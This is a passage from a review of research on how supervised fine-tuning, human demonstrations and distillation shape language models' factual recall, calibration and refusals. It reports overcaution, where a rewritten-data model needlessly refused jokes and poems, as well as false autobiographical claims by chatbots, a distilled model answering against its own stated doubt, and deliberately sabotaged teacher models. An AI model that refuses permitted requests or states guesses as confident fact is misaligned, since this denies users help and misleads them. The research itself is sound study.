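In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two groups of invented biographies, then on new ones whose answers overlapped with those of only one group. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on it, and then slowly declined. Early in this second stage, all the old representations shifted together in one direction, which hid the facts but preserved their positions relative to one another. The shift shrank once the model had learned the new facts, but smaller changes to the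 representations of individual facts kept accumulating. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

The losses in Kaplan and colleagues' model looked more like the slow decline, because the model's representations of real places shifted relative to one another. Some of those losses may therefore be lasting.

The most practical evidence of recovery comes from Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject, and used further pretraining to teach a model the details of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on four categories of questions. In one category, every question was about a person the model had not been taught about. In the other three, the questions were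 about people it knew. Accuracy on known people who were not in the fine-tuning set fell from 54% to 25% on average in the first category, and by about 1.5 points in the other three.

The damage was much milder when the category still included some people the model had stored facts about. This looks like a learned habit, though a different one from bluffing. If the name in a question never leads to a stored answer, the model can ignore the name without doing worse in training, and may then ignore it even for people it has stored facts about.

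Training on known facts at the end largely reversed the damage. Dang and colleagues first trained a model only on people it didn't know, then finished with people it did know, who made up 20% of all the training data. Its accuracy on other known people came close to that of a model trained on known people throughout, and was higher than that of a model trained on the same examples in shuffled order. Finishing with 5% known people also helped. The benefit extended to a category left out of this final training, so the model can't simply have been relearning facts and must have kept most of them.

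The errors also spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with the same meaning. Training on strangers cut accuracy by 25.6% on the same kind of question, by 16.6% on questions with similar wording and a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with different wording and the same meaning. So after training on "Who died first?", a model would tend to do worse on "Who died later?" than on the original question asked in different words.

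That doesn't fit well with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that codes did no harm, even though the codes appeared in exactly the same question as the real places. Perhaps the known facts in their training data kept the model recalling stored answers to that question, much as a few known people did in Dang and colleagues' categories.

Researchers also disagree about where in the network the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues blame reduced attention to the name in the question, and found that penalizing changes in attention reduced errors. But on real-world questions, attention to names fell further under the penalty even as accuracy improved, so reduced attention can't be the whole cause. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that attention patterns stayed stable in a small model that quickly lost old facts while training on new people. They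 reproduced the loss in a simple network with no attention layers. Mixing old examples into the training data helped only partly.

### Questions the model never could answer

These results make lost accuracy on known questions weak evidence that a model has learned to guess, because interference explains most of the loss better. They don't show that a model still admits ignorance on questions it could never answer, so learned guessing may still explain errors on those questions.

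Confident guessing can also arise without fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model on biographies of 64,000 invented people and tested it on 16,000 others it had not seen. For an unseen person, the best prediction gives each university a probability that matches how common it is. Once the model began to learn facts about individuals, it was overconfident in wrong answers about unseen people, though less confident than it was about people in its training data. This is worse than Gao's perfect imitator, whose token probabilities remain calibrated. Interference may contribute here too, since an unfamiliar name could bring up details of people with similar names. If so, a model could give confident answers about facts it never learned without having learned to guess.

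Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, measured directly whether fine-tuning stops a model from admitting ignorance. They started with two open assistant models that normally declined unanswerable questions and trained them on invented facts or recent news. After ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters, human judges found no appropriate admissions of ignorance on a set of unanswerable questions, for either model or any of the three training sets. One question asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025, which was after the models' training data ended. The original model said it wasn't aware of any such announcement. The fine-tuned one replied, "The death of a 14-year-old boy." (It was Pope Francis's.)

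That is the behaviour the guessing argument predicts, but every training target was both a new fact and a direct answer, so the experiment can't show which caused the harm. Training on familiar facts in the same format might also have taught the models never to decline to answer.

Shen and colleagues' remedy resembles self-distillation. They froze a random 80% of the parameters and penalised drift from the original model on copies of the training prompts that used made-up names. The models then admitted ignorance in at least 95% of cases. Keeping a model's outputs close to its earlier ones protects both old facts and old abstentions, so the remedy's success doesn't show whether the models had learned to guess or forgotten what they knew.

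*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* gives fairly strong evidence that a fine-tuned model can still detect its own ignorance. Even a probe trained on the original model's activations kept working after fine-tuning, and the recovery took only 60 training steps. Shen and colleagues, however, saw answerable and unanswerable questions merge in a plot of their model's activations, but a plot that keeps only a few dimensions can hide a difference a probe would find.

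Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trained Llama 3 8B on six mixtures of multiple-choice science questions, ranging from all unknown to all known. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions increased. On known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas on unknown questions both rose together. Training on familiar targets can therefore make a model overconfident, and training on unfamiliar ones can improve its calibration even if it also forgets old facts. However, the test measured token probabilities among fixed options, and the model could not decline to answer.

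Which of these errors a model makes matters for honesty. A model that now places Milan in Greece, however the user asks, is sincerely reporting a false belief. One that sometimes answers Greece and sometimes Italy, stating each as plain fact, is also badly calibrated. Neither error shows that the model has learned to bluff. Better evidence would be the model answering questions it used to decline, provided that a copy trained on the same number of familiar answers still declines them.

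## Human demonstrations, whole and trimmed

Most of the experiments so far used answers of a few words. A person who writes a full reply for a model to imitate also chooses its tone and length, decides whether to answer at all, and sometimes mentions their own life. SFT makes the model more likely to reproduce all of these, along with the facts.

### What people put in besides facts

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset in which volunteers played both the user and the assistant. The guidelines called for friendly, concise assistant replies that gave only information verified by credible sources and didn't dodge questions. Volunteers often did outside research before replying. A model trained on their replies learns to sound as if it has checked its facts, even though it can't check them. The website also showed a progress bar that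 encouraged longer messages, which conflicted with the guideline to be concise.

The organisers deleted messages with phrases such as "as a large language model" to catch volunteers who pasted in ChatGPT's answers. But the guidelines told volunteers writing as the assistant to warn users that a language model can be wrong on topics such as medicine and law. A message that gave this warning could be deleted if it used one of those phrases.

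Some things that people can truthfully write about themselves would be false if a model wrote them. Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, asked crowd workers whether a machine could truthfully give each of about 900 replies, drawn from nine sources. Most raters said a machine couldn't truthfully give about 30% of the replies in one set of chats between paid writers, or about 20% of those from Reddit. They accepted almost every reply about tasks such as restaurant bookings. They rejected about a third of the replies from Blender, a chatbot trained on a similar mixture of chats and Reddit posts. With only about 100 replies from each source, small differences mean little, but Blender clearly hadn't learned to leave such claims out.

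Willison's *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages* describes a smaller case in which the cause is easier to see. Ross Lazerowitz fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 140,000 of his own Slack messages, then asked it for a 500-word blog post. It replied, "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning". Lazerowitz could have kept that promise, but the model couldn't, because it would do nothing until the next prompt.

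The origin of another false claim is less certain. 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* reports that Meta's chatbot told a group of New York parents that its child attended a particular public school. It eventually apologised and said it had no children. The chatbot may have learned to make such claims from pretraining text, which contains many posts by parents, rather than from demonstrations.

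SFT can also teach a model to deny having a personal life. In tests on a small open model, *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that one such denial, beginning "As an AI language model, I don't have", had a near-zero probability after pretraining, although the phrase was in the data. SFT raised it roughly 200-fold. Evaluators still look for invented biographies, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a check for made-up childhoods, families and hobbies. Training on personal material may also have wider effects. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), it also changed how often models answered "I don't know".

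### Removing what the model can't recall

Becker and colleagues tried to remove the unknown facts from human demonstrations and keep everything else. They started with the first replies in 3,468 English OpenAssistant conversations. Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for everything except the base model's own answers:

1. GPT-5 mini lists what a student would need to be taught to write the reply. The list includes unstated knowledge, such as the three-line form of a haiku.
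2. The recall test described earlier, with two answers to each of five questions, sorts the claims that require stored knowledge into known and unknown.
3. GPT-5 mini edits out the unknown claims and changes as little else as possible. If too little remains, the target becomes "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

For Qwen 3 4B, the replies contained 64,301 claims. The pipeline kept the 38% that required no stored knowledge, such as opinions and inferences from the prompt. It removed 8,199 of the others and turned 302 replies into refusals. The pipeline would probably keep autobiographical claims such as "I visited last summer", because it checks for missing general knowledge and these claims aren't something a student could be taught.

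One volunteer wrote that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered 27% all ten times, confusing dark matter's share of matter with its share of all mass and energy. The rewriter deleted the figure and kept the rest of the definition. This avoids training the model on a fact it can't recall, but leaves its false belief in place. Another reply correctly identified a lyric from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The base model attributed it to U2 every time, so the rewriter made the training target a refusal, even though the model had shown no sign of doubt.

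The test also makes mistakes. The pipeline removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but the questions also asked for the city, and three answers named the wrong one, which was one more contradiction than the test allows. About 5% of the removed claims had support from at least six of the ten answers. Another 19% had no contradicting answers but too few supporting ones.

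### Five kinds of target

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with ordinary SFT and three other ways of preparing the same data:

- **FLAME** replaces the human reply with the base model's own text whenever a prompt requires factual knowledge. Its inventors also use preference training, which this comparison leaves out.
- **UNIT<sub>cut</sub>** removes claims to which the model gives a low probability in context.
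- **Evidence Rewrite** starts from the base model's own text, asks the model for a longer version, checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps the supported ones.

They tested the resulting models on biographies of 500 people and on WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 real-world subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The table shows the share of checked claims that the evidence supported, pooled over all answers that weren't refusals.

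| Qwen 3 4B trained on | WildHalu, supported | WildHalu, refusals | Biographies, supported | Biographies, refusals | Supported claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 76.6% | 2 | 36.0% | 4 | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 6 | 5,066 |
| UNIT<sub>cut</sub> | 81.2% | 0 | 45.1% | 3 | 5,043 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 1 | 42.3% | 6 | 3,663 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 55 | 56.2% | 252 | 2,561 |

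Simply using more data didn't help. Ordinary SFT on Tülu 3, a much larger instruction dataset, gave 34.4% on biographies with a single refusal.

FLAME's result shows why on-policy text isn't automatically safe. The base model's drafts contained guesses, and FLAME treated all of them as things the model knew. Training on them rewarded the model for guessing, much as training on facts it didn't know would. FLAME also discarded facts in the human replies that the model knew but hadn't mentioned in its drafts. The closest comparison is Evidence Rewrite without the request for a longer draft, which mainly adds fact-checking to FLAME's approach. It scored 79.2% on WildHalu and 37.8% on biographies, so false claims in the drafts were probably part of the problem. But the model stated only 2,453 supported claims in its biographies, less than half as many as with FLAME.

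Recall Rewrite has the highest scores, but most of the 20-point difference in the table comes from its declining the harder names. For the 248 people about whom both models wrote biographies, ordinary SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 and 8.0. The supported share was about 49% for ordinary SFT and 56% for Recall Rewrite.

Those refusals were usually justified. Only the Recall Rewrite model refused to describe 248 of the people, and for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were right. The ordinary model described the Danish archer Maja Jager, for example, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. The refusals were less accurate on WildHalu. The ordinary model described eight of the 55 refused subjects mostly correctly, including the drug Lovenox, for which all 21 of its claims were right.

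UNIT<sub>cut</sub> looks better than its place in the table suggests. The shares imply that it removed nearly a third of the false claims in the biographies, about 2,900, and lost only 18 supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 false claims but lost 2,500 supported ones. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusals in Recall Rewrite's training data from 302 to 100, the model's refusals on biographies fell from 252 to 66, and its supported share fell to 43.9%, slightly below that of UNIT<sub>cut</sub>. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies therefore depended on the refusal examples.

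With the number of refusal examples still at 100, the team tried a stricter filter that kept a claim only if both answers supported it on at least three questions, instead of one answer on at least two. The supported share rose from 43.9% to 49.8% on biographies, where refusals stayed almost the same (65), but slipped from 82.8% to 82.3% on WildHalu. The gain on biographies fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that barely known facts also do harm.

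For OLMo 3 7B, an open model, Becker and colleagues compared only ordinary SFT and Recall Rewrite. They also tested the developer's official versions after each stage of post-training. The final stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers.

| OLMo 3 7B | WildHalu, supported | Biographies, supported | Biographies, refusals | Supported claims in biographies |
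|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 77.9% | 37.3% | 3 | 5,347 |
| Recall Rewrite | 82.7% | 47.3% | 120 | 3,730 |
| Official, after SFT | 77.9% | 30.7% | 9 | 4,638 |
| Official, after DPO | 76.6% | 45.7% | 200 | 5,230 |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 51.8% | 229 | 4,860 |

Recall Rewrite did best on WildHalu, and the full official training did best on biographies. After DPO, the official model refused to write about far more people but still stated more supported facts overall, so frequent refusals don't necessarily reduce the total number of supported facts. The official models used different and larger training data, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference.

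### The same refusals with different answers

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of unknown claims, because the methods also change length, wording and the number of refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore built three versions of the Recall Rewrite data, each with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They varied how many of the knowledge-dependent claims in the answers were known, and kept the claims that required no stored knowledge in all three versions.

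| Known claims | Claims per training answer | Biographies, supported | Biographies, refusals | WildHalu, supported | WildHalu, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 51.8% | 214 | 84.7% | 97 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 39.5% | 13 | 78.7% | 45 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 39.1% | 4 | 79.0% | 22 |

Refusals made up 15% of every training set, so a model that copied that rate would have refused about 73 of the 500 people. The model trained on known claims refused 214, and the other two refused hardly anyone.

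This is probably because refusals teach a model when to refuse only if the answers it trains on are limited to facts it knows. The pipeline tended to put refusals where the base model knew less: the model knew 61% of the knowledge-dependent claims in those replies, compared with 82% elsewhere. When every answer contained only known facts, the model could learn to answer when it knew and refuse when it didn't. The other two sets also included 1,777 answers with facts it couldn't recall, so a lack of knowledge no longer signaled that it should refuse.

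This is better evidence for the guessing argument than lost accuracy on familiar questions. Interference between facts could explain why a model puts Milan in Greece, but it doesn't readily explain why a model trained on the same number of refusal examples stops refusing. But the test covers only one base model and one dataset. The first model's higher supported share on biographies must also be partly due to the 214 people it skipped.

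The near-tie between the models trained on 50% and 0% known claims suggests a threshold. If the harm grew in proportion to the unknown share, the middle model would have scored about 45.5% on biographies, halfway between the others. It scored 39.5%, so nearly all the damage was present once half the claims were unknown. The experiment can't show where the damage sets in between 0% and 50% unknown. Developers most need to know about that range because about 21% of the knowledge-dependent claims in the original human replies were unknown.

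A threshold might apply to each answer instead of the whole dataset. The team matched the proportions within each answer, so nearly every answer in the half-and-half set included something the model didn't know. If one unknown claim is enough to teach the model that it may answer without knowing, adding more would change little. About two-thirds of the original human replies contained at least one such claim. One could test this by comparing a dataset that puts unknown claims into a few answers with one that spreads the same number over many.

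Differences in the number of claims per answer complicate this reading. Unknown claims are rarer than known ones, so the team ran out of them sooner and the answers had fewer claims. The published totals imply that the three models' biographies averaged about 18, 22 and 19 checkable claims, in the order of the table. The first and last averages are close, so length can't explain the gap between those two models. But longer biographies tend to include more obscure details, so the middle model might have scored higher at equal length. That would make the harm look more gradual and weaken the case for a threshold.

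### What trimming costs

The Recall Rewrite model stated fewer supported facts and also refused more questions it should have answered. Becker and colleagues measured the refusals with UnknownBench, whose three parts each contain equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones rest on false premises or invented concepts. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

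| Unanswerable questions have | Refused correctly, human replies | Refused correctly, Recall Rewrite | Refused needlessly, human replies | Refused needlessly, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 56.6% | 64.1% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 43.9% | 66.3% | 12% | 27% |
| Random nouns replaced by invented ones | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24% | 47% |

Needless refusals roughly doubled in every part. For false premises, they rose by more than the correct ones did.

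The habit also spread to requests that require no facts. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for jokes, poems, riddles or opinions. When asked for a joke about someone who works at the IRS, it replied that it had insufficient information. The rewriter partly caused this, since it had turned the reply to "Tell me a funny joke!" into a refusal. It had also refused in seven cases where the pipeline had removed nothing. Code was involved in 31% of the rewriter's refusals, compared with 14% of its answers. Having the rewriter refuse only when the pipeline has removed something would prevent the clearest errors.

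Refusals inflate FActScore, and they also raise the pooled share of supported claims by leaving out people who are hard to write about accurately. When the Recall Rewrite model guesses, its guesses are no better. For example, it said that Glaceon, a wingless Pokémon, has light blue wings.

The method also depends on a capable outside model, which can introduce its own phrasing and its own judgement about what matters. Evidence Rewrite used an older model, GPT-4o mini, so the comparison between the two methods partly reflects the difference in outside models. Processing all 3,468 examples cost $43.98, or about 1.3 cents each. At that rate, a million examples would cost nearly $13,000. A developer would also have to repeat the base model's part of the process for every new model. Becker and colleagues consider the pipeline more useful as a precise diagnostic than as a way to prepare large training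 sets.

### Knowledge probing in practice

Meta had already used a related check in training Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers wanted post-training to make the model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Their knowledge probe started with snippets of pretraining text, and they used the resulting data to encourage the model to answer questions it knew about and refuse when unsure. Because pretraining text can be wrong, they also collected a small set of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or conflicting statements are common.

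*Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses a simplified version of this probe as a baseline. The baseline builds targets much as Cheng and colleagues did, but from a single answer to each question, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. It also evaluates each answer as a whole, whereas Recall Rewrite can remove a single date from a long answer.

Newer methods usually take more samples. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) takes ten answers and counts a question as known if at least seven are correct. A question the model answers correctly half the time would count as known about 17% of the time, compared with 50% under the one-sample rule. One of the baselines in *TruthRL* keeps even the abstentions on-policy. For questions the model never answers correctly, it selects one of the model's own reasoning traces that ends in "I don't know".

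More careful sampling won't fix every problem with these labels. *KARL* attributes needless refusals to SFT itself, arguing that models memorise stock refusals instead of learning a boundary that adapts to the question. The refused jokes fit that description. Different probes may also give conflicting results about what a model knows. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) tested six ways of probing knowledge on multiple-choice questions and found all of them inconsistent. A developer who switches probes may therefore remove different facts from the same human reply, even though the model hasn't changed.

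## Teachers that know more or have seen the answer

Many training targets now come from other models, which write faster and more cheaply than contractors. In distillation, the teacher may be a stronger model that stores more facts than the student, or a copy of the student with the correct answer, a hint or feedback added to its prompt. A stronger teacher, like a contractor, writes claims that the student can't recall. When the teacher is a copy with this extra information, the student can write every word of the training text and still learn a level of confidence based on evidence it won't have later.

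### Imitating a stronger model

In early 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to match it cheaply. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested this approach by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but on targeted tests the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The crowd workers had missed that the models learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy.

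So tone transfers more easily than knowledge, as the argument about confident guessing assumes. But the study does more to show that readers mistake fluency for knowledge than to show that imitation adds new errors.

### Distilled reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers often build a small one using SFT alone, training it on the working of a larger one. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve reasoning models with the non-reasoning versions they were built from. Five were distilled in this way, three were built with reinforcement learning alone, and four with SFT on worked answers followed by reinforcement learning. The models answered from memory, on questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a harder set whose makers looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

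| Training | Models | Change in accuracy, SimpleQA | Change in accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 points | −16.0 to +1.7 points |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 points | −29.9 to −5.6 points |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 points | +2.2 to +4.0 points |

Averaged over the two tests, every distilled model lost accuracy, from 0.4 points for Qwen3-14B to 9.6 for a distilled Llama 3.1 8B.

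Yao and colleagues call this hallucination, but accuracy also falls when a model never reaches an answer. A model stuck in a loop, for example, is useless but doesn't mislead anyone. One model trained only with reinforcement learning repeated an invented line from *House of the Dragon* until it reached its length limit. Such loops made up 10 to 18% of a distilled model's wrong answers, compared with about 6% for a model that had both kinds of training.

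Another of the study's examples is closer to dishonesty. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning and wrote twice that it wasn't sure. It then answered Fred Hager, without expressing any doubt. The study's answer key lists Keppard, though the Red Hot Peppers were Jelly Roll Morton's band. Answers that contradicted the reasoning made up only 1.0 to 1.7% of a distilled model's errors. That count excludes cases where the model kept the answer from its reasoning but left out the doubt.

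Calibration also got worse for two models. With confidence measured as the share of ten sampled answers that agree, expected calibration error rose from about 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 for a distilled Qwen2.5-14B. It fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for a GLM model trained with SFT and reinforcement learning. The distilled models ended up more consistent than accurate, but the figures don't show whether consistency rose or accuracy fell.

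None of this isolates distillation as the cause. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that these models differ in data, rewards and optimisation all at once, so a label such as "RL-only" describes a whole training recipe. They searched 58 sources for a matched comparison in which one specified change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability, and found none. They note that this leaves the question open and doesn't show that distillation is harmless. Yao and colleagues concede much of this, since they tested released models and trained none of their own.

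The baselines also differ in kind. For Qwen3-32B, the "before" and "after" models are the same model with its thinking mode off and on, so that comparison measures the effect of thinking, not of training. DeepSeek-R1's baseline is an assistant model, DeepSeek-V3, while most of the distilled models' baselines are pretrained models. The results may also depend on answer length. R1 beat its baseline on both sets of short questions, but Yu and colleagues cite a study of long answers in which R1 hallucinated more than the models it was compared with.

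A fair test would train one copy of a base model on a stronger model's reasoning and another on the base model's own correct reasoning, using the same questions and reasoning of similar length. Until someone runs this test on factual questions, the safest conclusion is that several distilled reasoning models recall facts less well than the models they started from. This could come from imitating claims the model doesn't know, from new training interfering with facts it had already learned, or from the focus on mathematics and code in the training data.

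### What happens to the teacher's doubts

A single written answer can hide a teacher's uncertainty. Suppose the teacher is as uncertain as the student about when Wrenfield died. The developer samples one answer, which happens to give 1868, and trains the student on it. That answer doesn't show that the teacher would have given 1874 if sampled again.

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that students trained on one sampled answer per question gave less varied answers than their teacher. With five answers per question, the students' variability followed the teacher's somewhat better ($R^2$ rose from 0.071 to 0.138), and their answers came closer to the reference answers. Training on one answer per question doesn't always reduce variety, though. Averaged over random draws, the loss on one sampled answer equals the loss on the teacher's full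 distribution, so a student can keep the spread if it learns the general pattern from many similar questions, but loses it if it memorises each draw. In another of their experiments, 20 students that learned from identical answers were slightly more varied than the teacher.

These experiments used GPT-2 and a smaller version of it, both tiny by current standards. Cui and Pei also judged answers by their overall similarity in meaning to a reference. That is a poor test of facts, since two sentences that give different years for Wrenfield's death would score as almost identical.

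A teacher can also score the student's attempts instead of writing its own. This keeps the text on-policy, but the scores may be wrong. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 attempts at each question from a small student and checked whether a larger teacher's probabilities, relative to the student's, favoured the correct attempts. On one set of hard knowledge questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher favoured wrong attempts over right ones in 60% of cases, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher did so in 66%. On mathematics, two Gemma teachers favoured wrong attempts in 22 to 27% of cases. The score sums over all the tokens in an attempt, so it depends on length as well as quality. Even so, a bigger teacher does not always score a small student's attempts more accurately.

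Zhan and colleagues also tried to make teachers that teach badly, by rewarding a model both for correct answers and for diverging from a smaller one. The altered 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 79.1% on a commonsense test, compared with 78.6% before, but its 4-billion-parameter student fell from 68.9% to 27.6%. Students of such teachers often answered knowledge questions with fluent falsehoods. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the students inherited a habit of guessing that the teachers had picked up in reinforcement learning. This is a hypothesis about sabotaged teachers, and neither the teachers' nor the students' confidence was measured directly. There is firmer evidence that a teacher's own accuracy is a poor guide to how safe it is to learn from.

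### Showing the model the answer

On-policy self-distillation does away with the stronger model. The student reads the question and writes an answer. A copy of the same model reads the question together with some privileged context, such as the correct solution. The copy doesn't write anything. It goes through the student's answer and assigns its own probabilities to the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those. In a common version, the loss is

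$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $z$ is the privileged context and training adjusts only the student's side. The frozen copy in Kaplan and colleagues' version of self-distillation had no such $z$, so it could hold the student back but not inform it.

The methods differ mainly in what they give the copy. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) gives it a demonstration answer from the dataset, and OPSD gives it a reference solution. Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) gives it either feedback or one of the student's own attempts that passed a checker.

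Suppose the student has written "Tobias Wrenfield died in" and the copy's context includes the year, 1871. The copy gives 1871 a probability near 1 of coming next, while the student gives it 0.05, so the student learns the date much as it would from SFT. If the student instead starts with "I'm not sure", training makes those words less likely, because a copy with the date in its context would hardly ever produce them. The copy has the answer to every question in the training set, so no question trains the student to hedge.

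Surprisal and edit distance do not reveal this because the student wrote the text; only the evidence distance is large. The copy may also favour phrases such as "following the example", which make sense only when the example is visible. Unless developers exclude those tokens from the loss, the student could learn to refer to texts that are not in its context.

### The argument for learned certainty

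In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of training makes models overconfident. They had models end each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. Let $\mu(x)$ be the chance that the student answers question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the chance of a correct answer given the privileged context $z$ as well. Their argument has three propositions.

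The information gap extends the reasoning about the imitation gap to confidence. A student without $z$ minimizes squared error by stating $\mu(x)$, but some error always remains.

Another is about what they call entropy collapse. The context makes the copy more certain about what to write, so its answers vary less than the student's would. Training towards those answers concentrates the student's probabilities on fewer options without giving it the evidence that justified the copy's certainty.

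The last is optimism bias. Developers choose contexts that help, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(x,z)-\mu(x)\bigr]>0$$

and a student that adopts the copy's confidence adopts an overestimate. If the student gets a question right 30% of the time and the copy, having read the solution, gets it right 98% of the time, the copy has good reason to write "0.98". The student doesn't.

Most of the miscalibration here comes from optimism bias. The information gap alone should leave the student well calibrated if helpful and misleading contexts balance out so that the copy's average success rate equals the student's, which isn't the case in training sets full of correct solutions. With that balance, the student's best guess at the copy's success rate would also be an accurate estimate of its own.

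Entropy collapse needs an extra step. The theory of the imitation gap says that the best student averages over what it can't see, which would restore the lost variety. But that result is for a loss that measures divergence from the teacher's side. The loss above measures it from the student's side (the "reverse" KL divergence), and its best student is a different kind of average:

$$p(a)\propto\exp\bigl(\mathbb{E}_z[\log q(a\mid z)]\bigr)$$

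where $q$ is the copy's distribution over answers. Take a batch of questions that the student can't tell apart, where the answer is A in 70% of cases and B in the rest, and suppose the copy always gives the right letter a probability of 99%. A student trained with the forward divergence settles on about 70% for A, which is correct. With the reverse divergence it settles on 86%. So the choice of loss can create overconfidence even when the contexts favour neither answer unfairly, though how much depends on how certain the copy is.

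### What the measurements show

Zhang and colleagues tested two models on chemistry questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. The table shows the models' average stated confidence and their overconfidence gap in percentage points.

| | Confidence before | After SDFT | After SDPO | Gap before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
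| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1% | 99.6% | 97.3% | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, science | 83.1% | 88.2% | 94.9% | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tools | 91.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

Self-distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight of the paper's comparisons, although the paper concludes that it widens the gap. Confidence rose every time, but accuracy rose more. On science questions, SDFT raised Qwen's stated confidence by 7.5 points and its accuracy by 18.1, from 31.0% to 49.1%.

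A model that is 97% sure and wrong half the time is still overconfident, but it was worse before training, so these results can't support the claim that self-distillation caused the overconfidence.

The evidence of harm is stronger for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measure how often a correct answer gets a strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen on tool use, SDFT cut this from 39.6% to 8.5%, presumably because nearly every answer now came with a confidence of 1.0. Users could no longer use confidence to tell which answers to check. The measure rose in two of the other three settings and fell in one, so SDFT doesn't consistently lower it.

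A comparison with GRPO further weakens the case against privileged context. Zhang and colleagues also trained the models with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and uses no informed copy of the model. GRPO left a higher calibration error than SDPO in three of the four settings. An ordinary correctness reward also provides no incentive to state confidence honestly, so privileged context isn't needed to explain the result.

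Some of the rise in confidence under SDFT may come from how the researchers formatted the demonstrations in the prompt. In the SDFT example that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, a user asks for the details of ten domain registrars. The demonstration looks up one of them, GoDaddy, and ends with "Confidence: 1.0". A copy of the model with this demonstration in its prompt can repeat the number without evaluating any evidence. The SDPO example, one of the model's own successful attempts, ends with a confidence of 0.8.

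### Overwriting the confidence

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), bases the target confidence on the student's own accuracy rather than on the informed copy. For each question, the student makes several attempts without help, a program checks them, and the share that are correct becomes the target confidence. The developer replaces the confidence number in both the student's answer and the copy's context with this target, then trains as before. Eight attempts per question are enough in practice, and SDPO already generates several, so CaOPD adds little computation.

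Applying this to SDFT cut Qwen's mean confidence on science questions from 97.2% to 38.2%, about 12 points below its accuracy of 50.0%. Its calibration error fell from 0.486 to 0.266. On tool use, mean confidence minus accuracy fell from 32.0 points to −0.7, but this average hid overconfidence on some answers that cancelled underconfidence on others, and the calibration error was still 0.228.

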